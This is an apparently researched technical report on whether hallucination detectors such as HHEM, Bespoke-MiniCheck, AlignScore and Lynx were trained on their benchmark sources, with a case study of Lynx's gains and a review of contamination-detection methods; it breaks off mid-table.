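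FLAN-T5's own results make this less puzzling. A 3-billion-parameter version averaged only 73.8 out of 100 when Longpre and colleagues tested it on held-back validation items from eight question-answering and NLI tasks in its training collection. Scores on these tasks peaked when the collection had about 200 tasks and fell as the team added more, with smaller models losing the most. WNLI would also have made up very little of the training, because Wei and colleagues sampled datasets roughly in proportion to their size, up to a limit.

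Exposure did help, however. When Longpre and colleagues removed the original 62-dataset collection from an equally weighted mix, the average on the eight tasks dropped from 64.9 to 55.3. No other part of the mix made nearly as much difference. So training on a family of datasets can add around 10 points and still leave a model with mediocre scores.

### Bespoke-MiniCheck, AlignScore and the 2026 probe

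Among the developers of detectors in HalluMix, Bespoke Labs describes its training data most clearly. According to *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the company fine-tuned InternLM2.5 on just 35,000 items. About 21,000 come from ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. Llama 3.1 405B generated the other 14,000, half by writing documents for existing claims and half by writing claims for existing documents.

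The company's main test is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets. To avoid contamination, the company chose its source texts independently of the benchmark and didn't design its synthetic errors around the kinds of mistake found there. These steps weren't meant to protect HalluMix, which didn't exist yet, but none of HalluMix's 18 sources appears in the list of training data.

Bespoke-MiniCheck had the largest surplus of any detector on SNLI, yet its developers didn't fine-tune it on that dataset, which counts against the suspicion that prior exposure raised its score. SNLI may still have been in the earlier training data of its base model, InternLM2.5. A simpler explanation is that the detector was trained on ANLI, which uses the same three labels as SNLI, so it learned the same task from many different sentences. That kind of training should carry over to new text better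 than memorised answers would, at least where the text is short and the claims are simple.

AlignScore, which isn't in HalluMix, shows how widely some developers collect training data. *AlignScore*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, describes 4.7 million training examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and summarisation. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that the developers turned every example into a context, a claim and a label. HalluMix's creators did much the same with their sources. If AlignScore was trained on SQuAD in this form, its training was much closer to the HalluMix test than FLAN-T5's was.

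SNLI is the most likely of the four datasets to be in AlignScore's training data. Zha, Yang and colleagues illustrate an inconsistent pair with a sentence about children "smiling and waving at camera" and the claim that the kids are frowning. The pair is in SNLI's training split, labelled "contradiction". A developer can borrow an example from a dataset without training on it, so the table lists SNLI as "likely" rather than "yes". It lists SQuAD as "possible" only because question answering was one of the seven tasks.

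The most recent detector in the table is the probe from *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. Its RealtimeQA training questions date from January 2024 to December 2025, and its developers also tested it on 365 questions from January to June 2026. Question dates can also rule out exposure in the base model, because nobody could have trained on a question about a June 2026 event before it happened, whereas SQuAD has been online since 2016.

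### Closed services and general models

Emery and colleagues describe the inputs and outputs of the two closed services, Azure Groundedness and Vertex AI Grounding, but not their training data, so readers can't tell whether either detector was trained on HalluMix's sources. Azure's surplus on SNLI and Vertex's smaller one on SQuAD therefore remain unexplained.

Quotient Detections and Ragas Faithfulness prompt a general model to do the judging, so the relevant training records are that model's. A user who changes the model behind Ragas also changes the detector's prior exposure to test data.

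Vectara's training records have become less informative over time. A reader can trace HHEM-1.0 back to SNLI in two steps, but the HHEM-2.1 announcement reports test results and doesn't identify the training data. The current detector, HHEM-2.3, is available only through Vectara's platform.

### Passages and answers in the training data of base models

Developers train a base model on too much web text to list everything in it, but they can search that text for test items. The results depend heavily on whether they search for passages or for answers.

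OpenAI published an early analysis of this kind with GPT-3 in 2020. The company had tried to filter test sets out of the training data, but a bug let some through. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that OpenAI found the bug only after training, when retraining would have cost too much, so it measured the effect instead. It treated a test item as potentially leaked if a run of around 13 words also appeared in the training data, then compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean items alone.

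Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure for the 137-billion-parameter model behind their first FLAN model (not FLAN-T5). Only 61 of DROP's 9,536 items and 106 of SQuAD 2.0's 11,873 were clean. When the team checked the matches by hand, nearly all of them were in the passages (99.6% for DROP and 97.2% for SQuAD 2.0). No DROP item had matches in both its question and its answer, and only five SQuAD items did. The training data therefore contained the Wikipedia articles, which is text exposure, but hardly ever the questions together with their answers. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI had also found almost complete overlap between the same two datasets and GPT-3's training data.

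The scores on clean items didn't show a consistent benefit from overlap with the training data. On SQuAD 2.0, the model scored 38.7 on the clean items and 41.3 overall, on a 100-point scale of how closely its answers matched the right ones. On DROP, it scored 33.0 on the clean items and 22.4 overall, so the supposedly leaked items were harder for it. With so few clean items, neither difference is strong evidence. Wei and colleagues also warn that clean items may differ from the rest in other ways, and that matching short runs of words produces false alarms.

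This search covered only the general training text. The same team put up to 30,000 SQuAD training examples, with answers, into the instruction-tuning collection that later went into FLAN-T5. They left out the whole group of reading tasks when testing their own model on SQuAD. A detector built on FLAN-T5 has therefore had far more exposure to SQuAD labels than the near-zero level that the overlap analysis alone would suggest.

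*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* searched C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train T5, for exact copies of test inputs, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. In QNLI, a dataset derived from SQuAD in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, 53.6% of the sentences appeared in C4 but only 1.8% of the questions did. The sentences come from Wikipedia, while crowdworkers wrote the questions for SQuAD. The search also found 15.2% of MultiNLI's premises and 14.2% of its hypotheses, and less than 5% of each for WNLI. It counted each part separately, so these figures don't show how often both parts of a pair appeared together. It found no uploaded datasets whose inputs had ended up in C4 with their labels.

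The search also found 15.5% of XSum's reference summaries in C4. This is a serious problem when testing systems that write summaries, because the reference summary is the answer. A detector has to decide whether a summary belongs to a particular article, and having seen the summary before isn't enough to decide that. HHEM-2.1-Open, whose base model's training included C4, scored only 0.606 on HalluMix's XSum items.

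A broader search, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), covered 82 datasets and four large collections of training text, including C4. It found 67 of the datasets in none of the four collections. But it found items from GLUE, the collection that WNLI belongs to, and concludes that they are "unusable for fair model evaluation". That seems too strong for classification tasks where only the text leaked. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* takes a milder view of training splits. It says that seeing their text without labels is usually harmless in classification, but can mislead when researchers claim a model did a task with few or no examples.

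These searches are possible because the collections are public. Many prompted detectors use GPT-4o-mini. Outsiders can't search its training data, so they have to rely on what OpenAI publishes about it.

### How evaluators dealt with known exposure

The usual remedy is to leave out of the test any dataset that the detector trained on. Vectara left out FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS when it tested HHEM-1.0 on TRUE, a collection of factual-consistency datasets. The detector's AUROC on the rest was 0.872. Zha and colleagues kept all 22 of AlignScore's test datasets but stated that the detector was not trained on 19 of them, so readers can look at those results separately.

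Sardana compared detectors that had different training data, testing five methods on six datasets. He left out Lynx's results on CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench because, by his account, Lynx had been trained on them. He therefore reported Lynx's results only on FinQA and ELI5, but reported the other methods' results on all six datasets.

Leaving those results out was reasonable, but the rule worked unevenly. HHEM stayed in the DROP comparison even though FLAN-T5 had very probably trained on DROP. Two other methods, a simple prompted judge and Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model, ran on GPT-4o-mini, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the six datasets that model was trained on. Under this rule, developers who list their training data lose results they would have kept by publishing nothing. Cleanlab also hosts the code for the study, and its product did best on several of the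 datasets. None of this makes the scores wrong, but even with the exclusions, the detectors weren't compared on equal terms.

Wei and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on no dataset of the same type. To test their model on NLI, they removed every NLI dataset from its training, along with the paraphrase datasets because the tasks are so similar. Bespoke-MiniCheck trained on 21,000 ANLI items, so under this rule none of its six NLI results in HalluMix would count as tests on unseen data, even though ANLI isn't one of HalluMix's sources. The rule is too strict for readers who only want to know whether the detector works on short, simple claims, but about right for those who want to know whether it can handle a kind of text it has never trained on.

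### Where the records fall short

If a developer doesn't name a dataset, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't used in training. Vectara introduces the datasets it names with "including", so there may be others, and Bespoke Labs says it added "high quality data sources" for its synthetic items but doesn't name them. Synthetic data can also expose a detector to a test set indirectly. If Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on SNLI, some of the claims it generated for Bespoke-MiniCheck could resemble SNLI's, and no list of datasets would show this.

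Searching the training text for exact matches misses reworded items. It would catch the two SNLI pairs that Vectara copied onto HHEM-1.0's card but not the three that it edited. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites researchers who count even translations and swapped synonyms as contamination. Loosening the search to find such cases also produces more false matches.

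Training records also omit any thresholds or prompts that a developer tuned on a test set, and even a complete record would not show how much exposure affected the scores. For example, HHEM-2.1-Open has the same kind of documented exposure to SNLI and WNLI, but its accuracy on the two differs by 34 points.

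## One detector compared with its base model

Comparing a detector with its base model shows how much training raised its score on each dataset. Lynx is a good case because the necessary documents are public. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) describes the training set, names the base models and gives scores for the detector and the base models on each part of HaluBench, the benchmark released with the detector. The models date from July 2024 and are far behind current ones, so this is a historical case.

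### How HaluBench and the training data were made

HaluBench has about 15,000 items, each with a question, a source text, an answer and a label. The team took 10,000 of them from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth. They built the other four sub-datasets, with 1,000 items each, from DROP, PubMedQA, CovidQA (questions about COVID-19 research articles) and FinanceBench (questions about company accounts, which Patronus AI had published in 2023).

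These four sources contain only right answers, so the team used GPT-4o to create wrong ones. They gave it the question, the right answer and the passage, and asked for a subtle change that would make the answer wrong but leave it looking valid. In one DROP passage, the Chiefs kick a 42-yard field goal and the Rams kick a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". Half the items in each of the four sub-datasets have altered answers. Expert annotators checked 50 items from each and agreed with 90% to 96% of the labels, so a few percent may be wrong.

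The team made Lynx's training data the same way. The data has 2,400 items, 600 each from the training splits of RAGTruth, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, and the team altered 300 of the answers from each source. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for every label. For an altered answer, the team told GPT-4o what the change was and asked why the result was unfaithful. For a right answer, GPT-4o explained how the answer matched the passage. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 on these explanations and labels.

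Lynx therefore had both label exposure and construction exposure on DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, and probably only construction exposure on FinanceBench. It had label exposure on RAGTruth, but the hallucinations in that test are mistakes that models made unprompted, not alterations by GPT-4o. It had neither kind of exposure on HaluEval, as far as the records show.

### The gains

The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. The last column compares the 70-billion-parameter Lynx with Llama 3 70B.

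| Sub-dataset | Source in training data | Altered by GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Lynx 8B | Gain (8B) | Gain (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | No | No | 83.1 | 85.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| RAGTruth | Yes | No | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| FinanceBench | Probably not | Yes | 55.0 | 72.5 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| DROP | Yes | Yes | 58.2 | 77.8 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| CovidQA | Yes | Yes | 75.2 | 96.3 | 21.1 | 12.5 |
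| PubMedQA | Yes | Yes | 70.7 | 85.2 | 14.5 | 7.8 |

According to the paper's text, both sizes of Lynx improved on every task, but in its reported scores the 8B model did not improve on RAGTruth and the 70B model did worse.

Judging by the published scores, training on GPT-4o's alterations helped the detector more than familiarity with the source datasets. Its gains average 13.8 points on the four sources in the training data and 10.1 on the other two, a difference that should be much larger if familiarity were the main cause. The gap is far wider when the sub-datasets are grouped by construction method, with average gains of 18.2 points on the four that GPT-4o altered and 1.3 on the two it didn't. The 70B model shows the same pattern, with average gains of 8.4 and about 5 points by source, and 11.5 and −1.1 by construction. Neither grouping appears in the paper, so these averages were calculated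 from its scores.

The overall gain of the 8B Lynx model also depends on how the scores are averaged. Ravi and colleagues weight the six sub-datasets equally, which gives a gain of 12.5 points. HaluEval makes up two thirds of the items, though, and weighting every item equally reduces the gain to 6.6 points.

Familiarity with the sources may still have helped. The 8B model gained most on CovidQA, where the training and test texts probably overlap most. deepset's *Dataset Card for COVID-QA* lists a single split of 2,019 questions about 147 articles, or about 14 per article. Lynx's training and test sets include 1,600 of those questions, plus 200 more if the team divided its validation items evenly among the four sources. Unless the team also kept the articles separate, nearly every test question would concern an article that Lynx had trained on.

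Lynx 70B's results against GPT-4o may also reflect a benefit from familiar sources. Lynx 70B beat GPT-4o by 0.9 points on average, and almost all of that lead comes from DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, where it was ahead by 2.1, 2.5 and 8.3 points. On FinanceBench, which has the same kind of alteration, it was 3.9 points behind. GPT-4o may just be better at financial calculations, but a buyer with a new kind of document should give the FinanceBench result more weight than the average.

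### Is six sub-datasets enough?

Six sub-datasets can be divided into a group of four and a group of two in 15 ways. Dividing them by how they were constructed gives the widest gap of the 15, which would happen by chance one time in 15, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The 70B result adds little, because both models had the same training data and were evaluated on the same test. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tests some probes on HaluBench, makes a related criticism of probe research, arguing that results from one or two benchmarks and a single model can't separate a real signal from overfitting.

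The case for construction over familiarity depends mostly on two of the six test sets, FinanceBench and RAGTruth, and there are doubts about both. The other four can't separate the two explanations, because DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA had both kinds of exposure and HaluEval had neither.

It is unclear whether Lynx trained on FinanceBench. The paper's introduction lists it as a training source, along with CovidQA, PubMedQA and DROP, but the section on training lists RAGTruth in its place. Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* gives the same list as the introduction. The training section is more believable, because four sources of 600 items make exactly 2,400 and leave no room for a fifth. Patronus AI's cards for the original 8B model and the later version 1.1, and the 70B card on Hugging Face, also name RAGTruth and not FinanceBench. But all three introduce the list with "including",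 so the lists may be incomplete and don't settle the matter. If Lynx did train on FinanceBench, the average gain would be 14.5 points on familiar sources and 2.6 on the only unfamiliar one, HaluEval. Familiarity would then explain the results nearly as well, except for the zero gain on RAGTruth.

It is unclear what the RAGTruth training items looked like. Taken literally, the paper says that the team altered 300 answers from every source, including RAGTruth. Lynx would then have trained on altered RAGTruth answers and been tested on a different kind of error, so a gain of zero is about what construction exposure predicts. But RAGTruth already contains human-annotated hallucinations, and the team may have used those instead. In that case, Lynx had construction exposure on RAGTruth too and did not improve.

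### Room for improvement

Llama 3 8B already scored 80% or more on HaluEval and RAGTruth, against 55% to 75% on the other sub-datasets, so it had less room to improve on those two. Llama 3 70B gives a fairer comparison because it started at a similar level on four sub-datasets (87.0% on HaluEval, 85.0% on CovidQA, 83.8% on RAGTruth and 82.6% on PubMedQA). Fine-tuning added 12.5 points on CovidQA and 7.8 on PubMedQA, but only 1.4 on HaluEval, and it lowered the RAGTruth score by 3.6. The starting level therefore explains little of the difference in how fine-tuning changed these four scores.

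A lower ceiling on scores might explain more. No model in the paper's main comparison scored above 88.4% on HaluEval or 85.0% on RAGTruth, while Lynx 70B reached 97.5% on CovidQA. If many of HaluEval's labels are wrong or debatable, even an excellent detector would score only around 90%, and a base model at 87% would have almost no room to improve.

Accuracy is a poor measure on RAGTruth because 740 of the 900 items are faithful. A program that always answers "faithful" scores 82%, higher than either size of Lynx. Llama 3 8B and Lynx 8B could both score 80.0% while catching very different numbers of hallucinations.

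Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of how misleading accuracy can be in *From Detection to Diagnosis*. They trained a detector, HDM-4B-RL, from a small general model, Qwen3-4B, and tested both on HaluBench. On the RAGTruth portion, the detector was less accurate than its base model (76.8% against 78.8%), but its balanced accuracy was higher (74.9% against 60.6%). They also retested Lynx v1.1, which had an accuracy of 81.1% on RAGTruth. Their precision and recall figures imply that it caught only 39 of the 160 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 49 faithful answers. Without similar figures for Lynx's base model, Llama 3 8B, we can't tell whether training made Lynx better or worse at catching these errors.

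More training on RAGTruth helped only a little. Because Lynx 70B had scored lower than its base model on RAGTruth, Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth items to the training data. The new model scored 85.8%, which was 5.6 points above Lynx but only 2.0 above Llama 3 70B, a difference that could be chance on 900 items. Its scores on the four altered sub-datasets fell slightly. Training on only 600 items from DROP, plus the altered answers from other sources, had raised the 70B model's DROP score by 17 points. Exposure seems to raise scores much more when the hallucinations all come from one prompt than when they are the varied mistakes that models make without being asked to.

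### What Lynx could have learned from the alterations

A large gain on altered answers may be real. To reject "Rams", a detector has to find both kicks and compare them, and training on such items might teach it to check details carefully. That skill would carry over to other text, unlike the ability to recognise GPT-4o's alterations. HaluBench can't show which of these a detector has learned, because GPT-4o made the alterations in both the training data and the test.

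The altered answers probably contain no obvious giveaway. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, a blog post written with Patronus AI, mapped HaluBench's answers so that those with similar meanings appear close together. Hallucinated and faithful answers formed separate clusters in the HaluEval part, but not noticeably in the parts Patronus AI had built. Both companies had an interest in that result, and the check was visual. Such a map would also be unlikely to show a small habit of phrasing or a preference for changing numbers over names.

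HDM-4B-RL is a useful contrast because its training data came from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues generated 18,453 items from Wikipedia articles, using other models to insert errors, such as changing a red rose to pink or breaking a step in a calculation. Compared with Qwen3-4B, the detector gained 8.8 points of accuracy on HaluEval, where Lynx had gained little. It gained 4.8 on CovidQA, 1.6 on FinanceBench and 0.2 on PubMedQA, and lost 1.1 on DROP. So fine-tuning for hallucination detection doesn't always produce a big gain on the sub-datasets that GPT-4o altered.

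However, the contrast is imperfect because Qwen3-4B reasons before answering and already scored 76% to 88% on those four sub-datasets. With that reasoning switched off, HDM-4B-RL gained 10.1 points on PubMedQA. Liu and colleagues also used four models, including Lynx, to check their training labels, so some of what Lynx had learned may have passed into the new detector.

### Lynx on HalluMix

HalluMix uses two of Lynx's training sources, DROP and PubMedQA, but Emery and colleagues made the hallucinations differently. For DROP, they swapped answers within the passage. If Lynx had learned only to spot GPT-4o's alterations, it shouldn't have much of an advantage on this data. Yet Lynx v1.1 beat the next best detector by 7 points on DROP and by 26 on PubMedQA.

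These results fit prior exposure to the sources, but Lynx also came first on NarrativeQA (0.916) and GovReport, which its records don't list. After allowing for difficulty, its surplus is 14 points on DROP, a training source, and 19 points on both GovReport and summaries of arXiv papers, which are also unlisted. The surplus on DROP is therefore weak evidence of exposure, because Lynx did even better on sources it probably never saw.

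Lynx's largest surplus, on PubMedQA, is harder to explain. Long responses can't be the whole reason, because HHEM also reads the response as a whole and does about as well as Lynx on long summaries, but it scored only 0.670 on PubMedQA. The answers in PubMedQA are conclusions from research abstracts, and they often claim a little more than the reported figures show. Lynx trained on 600 items from this dataset and may have learned to label such conclusions as faithful. That would help it on PubMedQA but might be a disadvantage for a hospital that wants stricter checking.

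### Different scores for the same detector

The published scores aren't entirely consistent either. Patronus AI's card for Lynx v1.1 reports 77.5% on DROP, but Liu and colleagues got 64.8% from the same model on the same sub-dataset and don't explain the difference. Their other five results are within 1.3 points of the card's, so a general problem with their set-up seems unlikely.

We can roughly test how much the main comparison depends on one set of figures by replacing the original Lynx 8B scores with those Emery and colleagues report for v1.1. The test is rough because they describe v1.1 as a Llama 3.1 model, while the base scores are for Llama 3. With their scores, the average gain becomes 16.5 points on altered sub-datasets and 2.5 on the others. The difference between sources almost disappears, with average gains of 12.0 points on familiar sources and 11.6 on unfamiliar ones.

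An older product page, Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model*, gives another set of scores for "Lynx (8B)", including 85.67% on RAGTruth instead of 80.0%. With these scores, the gains average 17.8 points on altered sub-datasets and 5.8 on the others, a narrower but still large gap. According to the same page, Lynx 2.0 was trained on long texts from finance and medicine and scored 3.4% higher than v1.1 on HaluBench. Since three of HaluBench's six sub-datasets are about finance or medicine, that improvement is weak evidence of how the newer version would handle other subjects.

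### Lynx in 2026

Liu and colleagues found that general models with reasoning had overtaken Lynx in average macro F1, which is the mean of the separate F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful items. Across HaluBench and SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 82.6, Qwen3-32B 81.7 and Lynx v1.1 77.3. Lynx still had the best score on CovidQA and PubMedQA, both in its training data, and on HaluEval, which wasn't. It trailed o4-mini by more than 11 points on DROP and FinanceBench. Its accuracy on SummEval was 78.1%, lower than the 81.6% from always answering "faithful".

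Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, used Lynx 70B to check answers to questions about maternal and newborn health. Several models used the relevant guideline passages to answer 2,989 questions, Lynx checked each answer, and GPT-5 reviewed every answer Lynx rejected. Among the rejected answers from the model Ren chose to deploy, run with its original prompt, GPT-5 classed 79 as hallucinations and 90 as refusals or answers that were only incomplete. Ren reports that Lynx's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 0.36 to 0.57, although the published counts imply a higher figure for some models and prompts.

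Lynx's training may have contributed to these false alarms. Ravi and colleagues define a response as faithful if it agrees with the passage, even if it doesn't answer the question. But in their question-answering training data, the faithful examples were all correct answers and the hallucinated ones were all incorrect. A model trained on this data could learn to reject anything that isn't a complete, correct answer.

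Ren's further claim that Lynx catches almost everything is less certain. When GPT-5 checked samples of 50 answers that Lynx had passed, it found enough problems to suggest that 19% of the deployed model's answers contained hallucinations, not the 2.6% found through Lynx. Ren distrusts the higher estimate because GPT-5 counted medically sound details that weren't in the passages. But Lynx's prompt forbids such details, so at least some of them were misses by its own standard. Altered answers would have given Lynx little practice at catching these details, because GPT-4o's task was to make a right answer wrong, not to add true but unsupported information.

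Patronus AI has retired Lynx as a product, according to its *Lynx* page, though the paper remains public. The company has also retired its evaluation platform and now develops training data and simulated environments for AI agents, according to its *Research* page.

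## Tests that look for exposure in the model itself

A detector's documentation may not list everything in its training data, so researchers have developed tests that check for exposure independently. Depending on the test, they need the training data, the probabilities a model gives to each word, its written answers, or only its scores. No published work appears to have used these tests on a hallucination detector. Evidence about their error rates comes from general language models, including some with public training data.

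### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, an auditor can search it for the test items. The usual method, an n-gram overlap search, looks for runs of *n* words from each item. *n* is often 13, as in OpenAI's search for GPT-3. The search doesn't use the model, so it works equally well whether the detector writes explanations or returns a single number.

The result depends heavily on which collection the auditor searches. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), more than 400 of 1,000 sampled SQuAD items overlapped with DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web pages. Fewer than 50 overlapped with the Pile, an older collection, and fewer than 50 with a web crawl from early 2025.

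Many of these matches may be harmless copies of SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives SQuAD as an example of a dataset where overlap searches raise false alarms. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), similarly reports that when the team inspected datasets with high overlap but almost no effect on scores, they often found no real contamination, or overlap that didn't give away the answer.

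Short test items are hard to check by text overlap. The SNLI premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" has only seven words, so a search for shared 13-word runs can't find it. Searching for the whole sentence doesn't help much, because a sentence like "The man is asleep" appears in any large collection, with or without SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, therefore ignored whole-sentence matches of fewer than 13 words. Under that rule, an auditor could miss many SNLI sentences that were in the training data.

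An exact search also misses reworded test items, such as the SNLI pairs that Vectara edited for HHEM-1.0's card. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that rephrased questions often get past n-gram filters, and *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that translations do too. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that, on its set of multiple-choice questions, an exact search of training collections was significantly less accurate than a web search that could also find near matches.

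### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a particular text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it trains on, so an unusually high probability is a clue. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a widely used score called Min-K% Prob. It looks only at the least likely tokens in the text, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few surprising words and seen text contains fewer:

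Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum covers the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. The team found that *k* = 20 worked best, so the score for a ten-token sentence is the average log probability of its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the score is (−4.61 − 3.00)/2 = −3.80. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score rises to −1.41, and the sentence looks more like training data.

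Shi and colleagues tested the score on old Wikipedia articles about events, which the models had probably trained on, and on articles about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have trained on. The score had an average AUROC of 0.72 across five models and did worse on shorter texts.

Even 0.72 may be too high, because the two groups of articles also differ in age, and a score could separate them partly by telling old news from new. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how serious this kind of problem can be. When its "seen" and "unseen" texts came from different collections, a classifier that read only the texts separated them with an AUROC of 0.95. The classifier had no access to the language model, so it couldn't have detected any memory of the training data.

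The methods do much worse when the comparison is fairer. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. The team attributes this to the models training on a huge amount of text only a few times, and to the fuzzy boundary between seen and unseen text.

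*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Shi, is the most careful recent test. It used OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, and matched seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier that read only the texts did no better than guessing, as it should if the matching worked. The best of the 18 methods tested had an AUROC of 0.68. Min-K% Prob had 0.66, and Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on it, had 0.56. Without the matching, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42 in either direction, so an auditor with a poorly matched comparison can't tell which way the result is biased.

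The big exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the better methods averaged 0.88 and several were almost perfect with the largest model. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) says that methods which don't search the training data are ineffective for accurately detecting contamination, but this result shows that the claim is too sweeping. SNLI and SQuAD are also purpose-built datasets, so they may be easy to detect too. We don't know, because the benchmark leaves out the most relevant part of OLMo 2's training data, the FLAN instruction data. The team couldn't find seen and unseen FLAN items of matching length.

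SNLI's plain wording can also cause false positives. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. The SNLI sentence "Some men are playing a sport" is short and has no unusual words, so the test could easily flag it as training data even if the model never saw it.

### Testing a whole dataset at once

Weak signals from single items can add up over a dataset. The LLM Dataset Inference method computes several membership scores for each item in the suspect dataset and in a reference set the model hasn't seen. It then trains a simple classifier to combine the scores and tests whether the suspect items score higher on average. This works only if the two sets are alike in every way except exposure.

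Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two others on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Under good conditions, LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 results right on four parts of the Pile. Another method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other items from the same dataset lowers its confidence. It flagged every training and test split of those four parts, so it got half of them right.

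The results on OLMo 2 are more worrying for anyone who wants to audit SQuAD or SNLI. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test split as the reference for its training split. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training split, but it also flagged the training splits of DROP and MMLU, a general knowledge test, at all three model sizes. The team counts these as false alarms and suggests that the splits differ in difficulty or style.

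For DROP, that verdict may be wrong. OLMo 2's training included FLAN data, and Google's original FLAN collection contained DROP. If OLMo 2's version did too, the method was right to flag DROP, which had been mislabeled as unseen. FLAN can't explain the flags on MMLU this way, because MMLU was not one of its sources.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A model that trained on a copy of a dataset may also have learned the order of its items. Oren and colleagues use this to build a test that doesn't need a reference set. They cut the dataset into *r* consecutive blocks and calculate, for each block *i*:

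*sᵢ* = log *p*(items in published order) − average of log *p*(same items, shuffled)

The test statistic is the average over all blocks, *s* = (1/*r*) Σ *sᵢ*. If the items are interchangeable and the model never saw the file, *s* should be about zero. A t-test checks whether *s* is above zero. For example, suppose *s* is 1.2 over 50 blocks and the standard deviation of the *sᵢ* is 4. Then *t* = 1.2/(4/√50) = 2.1, and a value at least this high would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

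Researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The exposure test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, including a set of 1,000 MultiNLI items, for which the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. It missed all three sets that appeared once. In a follow-up, the test became reliable when a set appeared about four times.

SNLI and SQuAD don't suit this test in their published form. SNLI lists the hypotheses for one caption in a row, and SQuAD groups its questions by paragraph. A competent language model gives a caption a higher probability when it has just appeared, so the published order would get a higher probability than a shuffled one even if the model had never seen the dataset. Oren and colleagues avoided this by shuffling their sets before training on them. An auditor of SNLI could keep each caption's hypotheses together and shuffle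 only the groups.

A bigger problem is that developers normally shuffle their fine-tuning data. A detector could have been trained on every labelled pair in SNLI without seeing them in the published order. The test is therefore better at finding a copied file in a base model's web data than at finding out whether a detector was trained on the labels.

### Asking the model to complete a known item

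An auditor can ask a generative model to reproduce the dataset. Sainz and colleagues got ChatGPT to write out the first lines of the training split of CoNLL-2003, a set of labelled news sentences.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) use a more controlled version in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They give the model the name of the dataset, the split, the first part of an item and its label, and ask for the rest. They then repeat the request without naming the dataset. The first part of one WNLI item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 gave the exact second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top after the chase.

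Their best method samples ten items from a split and flags the whole split if the model reproduces one exactly or two almost exactly. With GPT-4, it flagged splits of WNLI and XSum, both of which are in HalluMix. Any prompted detector that runs on GPT-4 may therefore score higher on HalluMix because the model has already seen some of the data.

The method agreed with human judges on 92% to 100% of the splits, but this is limited evidence that it detects exposure. The judges were also comparing the completions with the originals and could not check GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI keeps private. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and the method detected all three. In the OLMo-Detect tests, where the training data was known, a version of the same approach had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A model can train on a text without being able to recite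 it, so a failed completion is only weak evidence that the text was not in the training data.

Reproducing a test item isn't always strong evidence that a model has seen it before. Short SNLI hypotheses are often predictable. For example, "The cat waited at the top" is a fairly obvious sentence to write when the label is "entailment". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a related problem when they hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the model got 43% to 70% right, mostly because the word also appeared in the other sentence. It got 23% to 35% right when they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item.

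### Which tests work on a detector that returns one number

HHEM-2.1-Open returns only a number, so it can't complete a sentence or give a probability for each word.

| Test | What it needs | Works on a detector that returns one number? |
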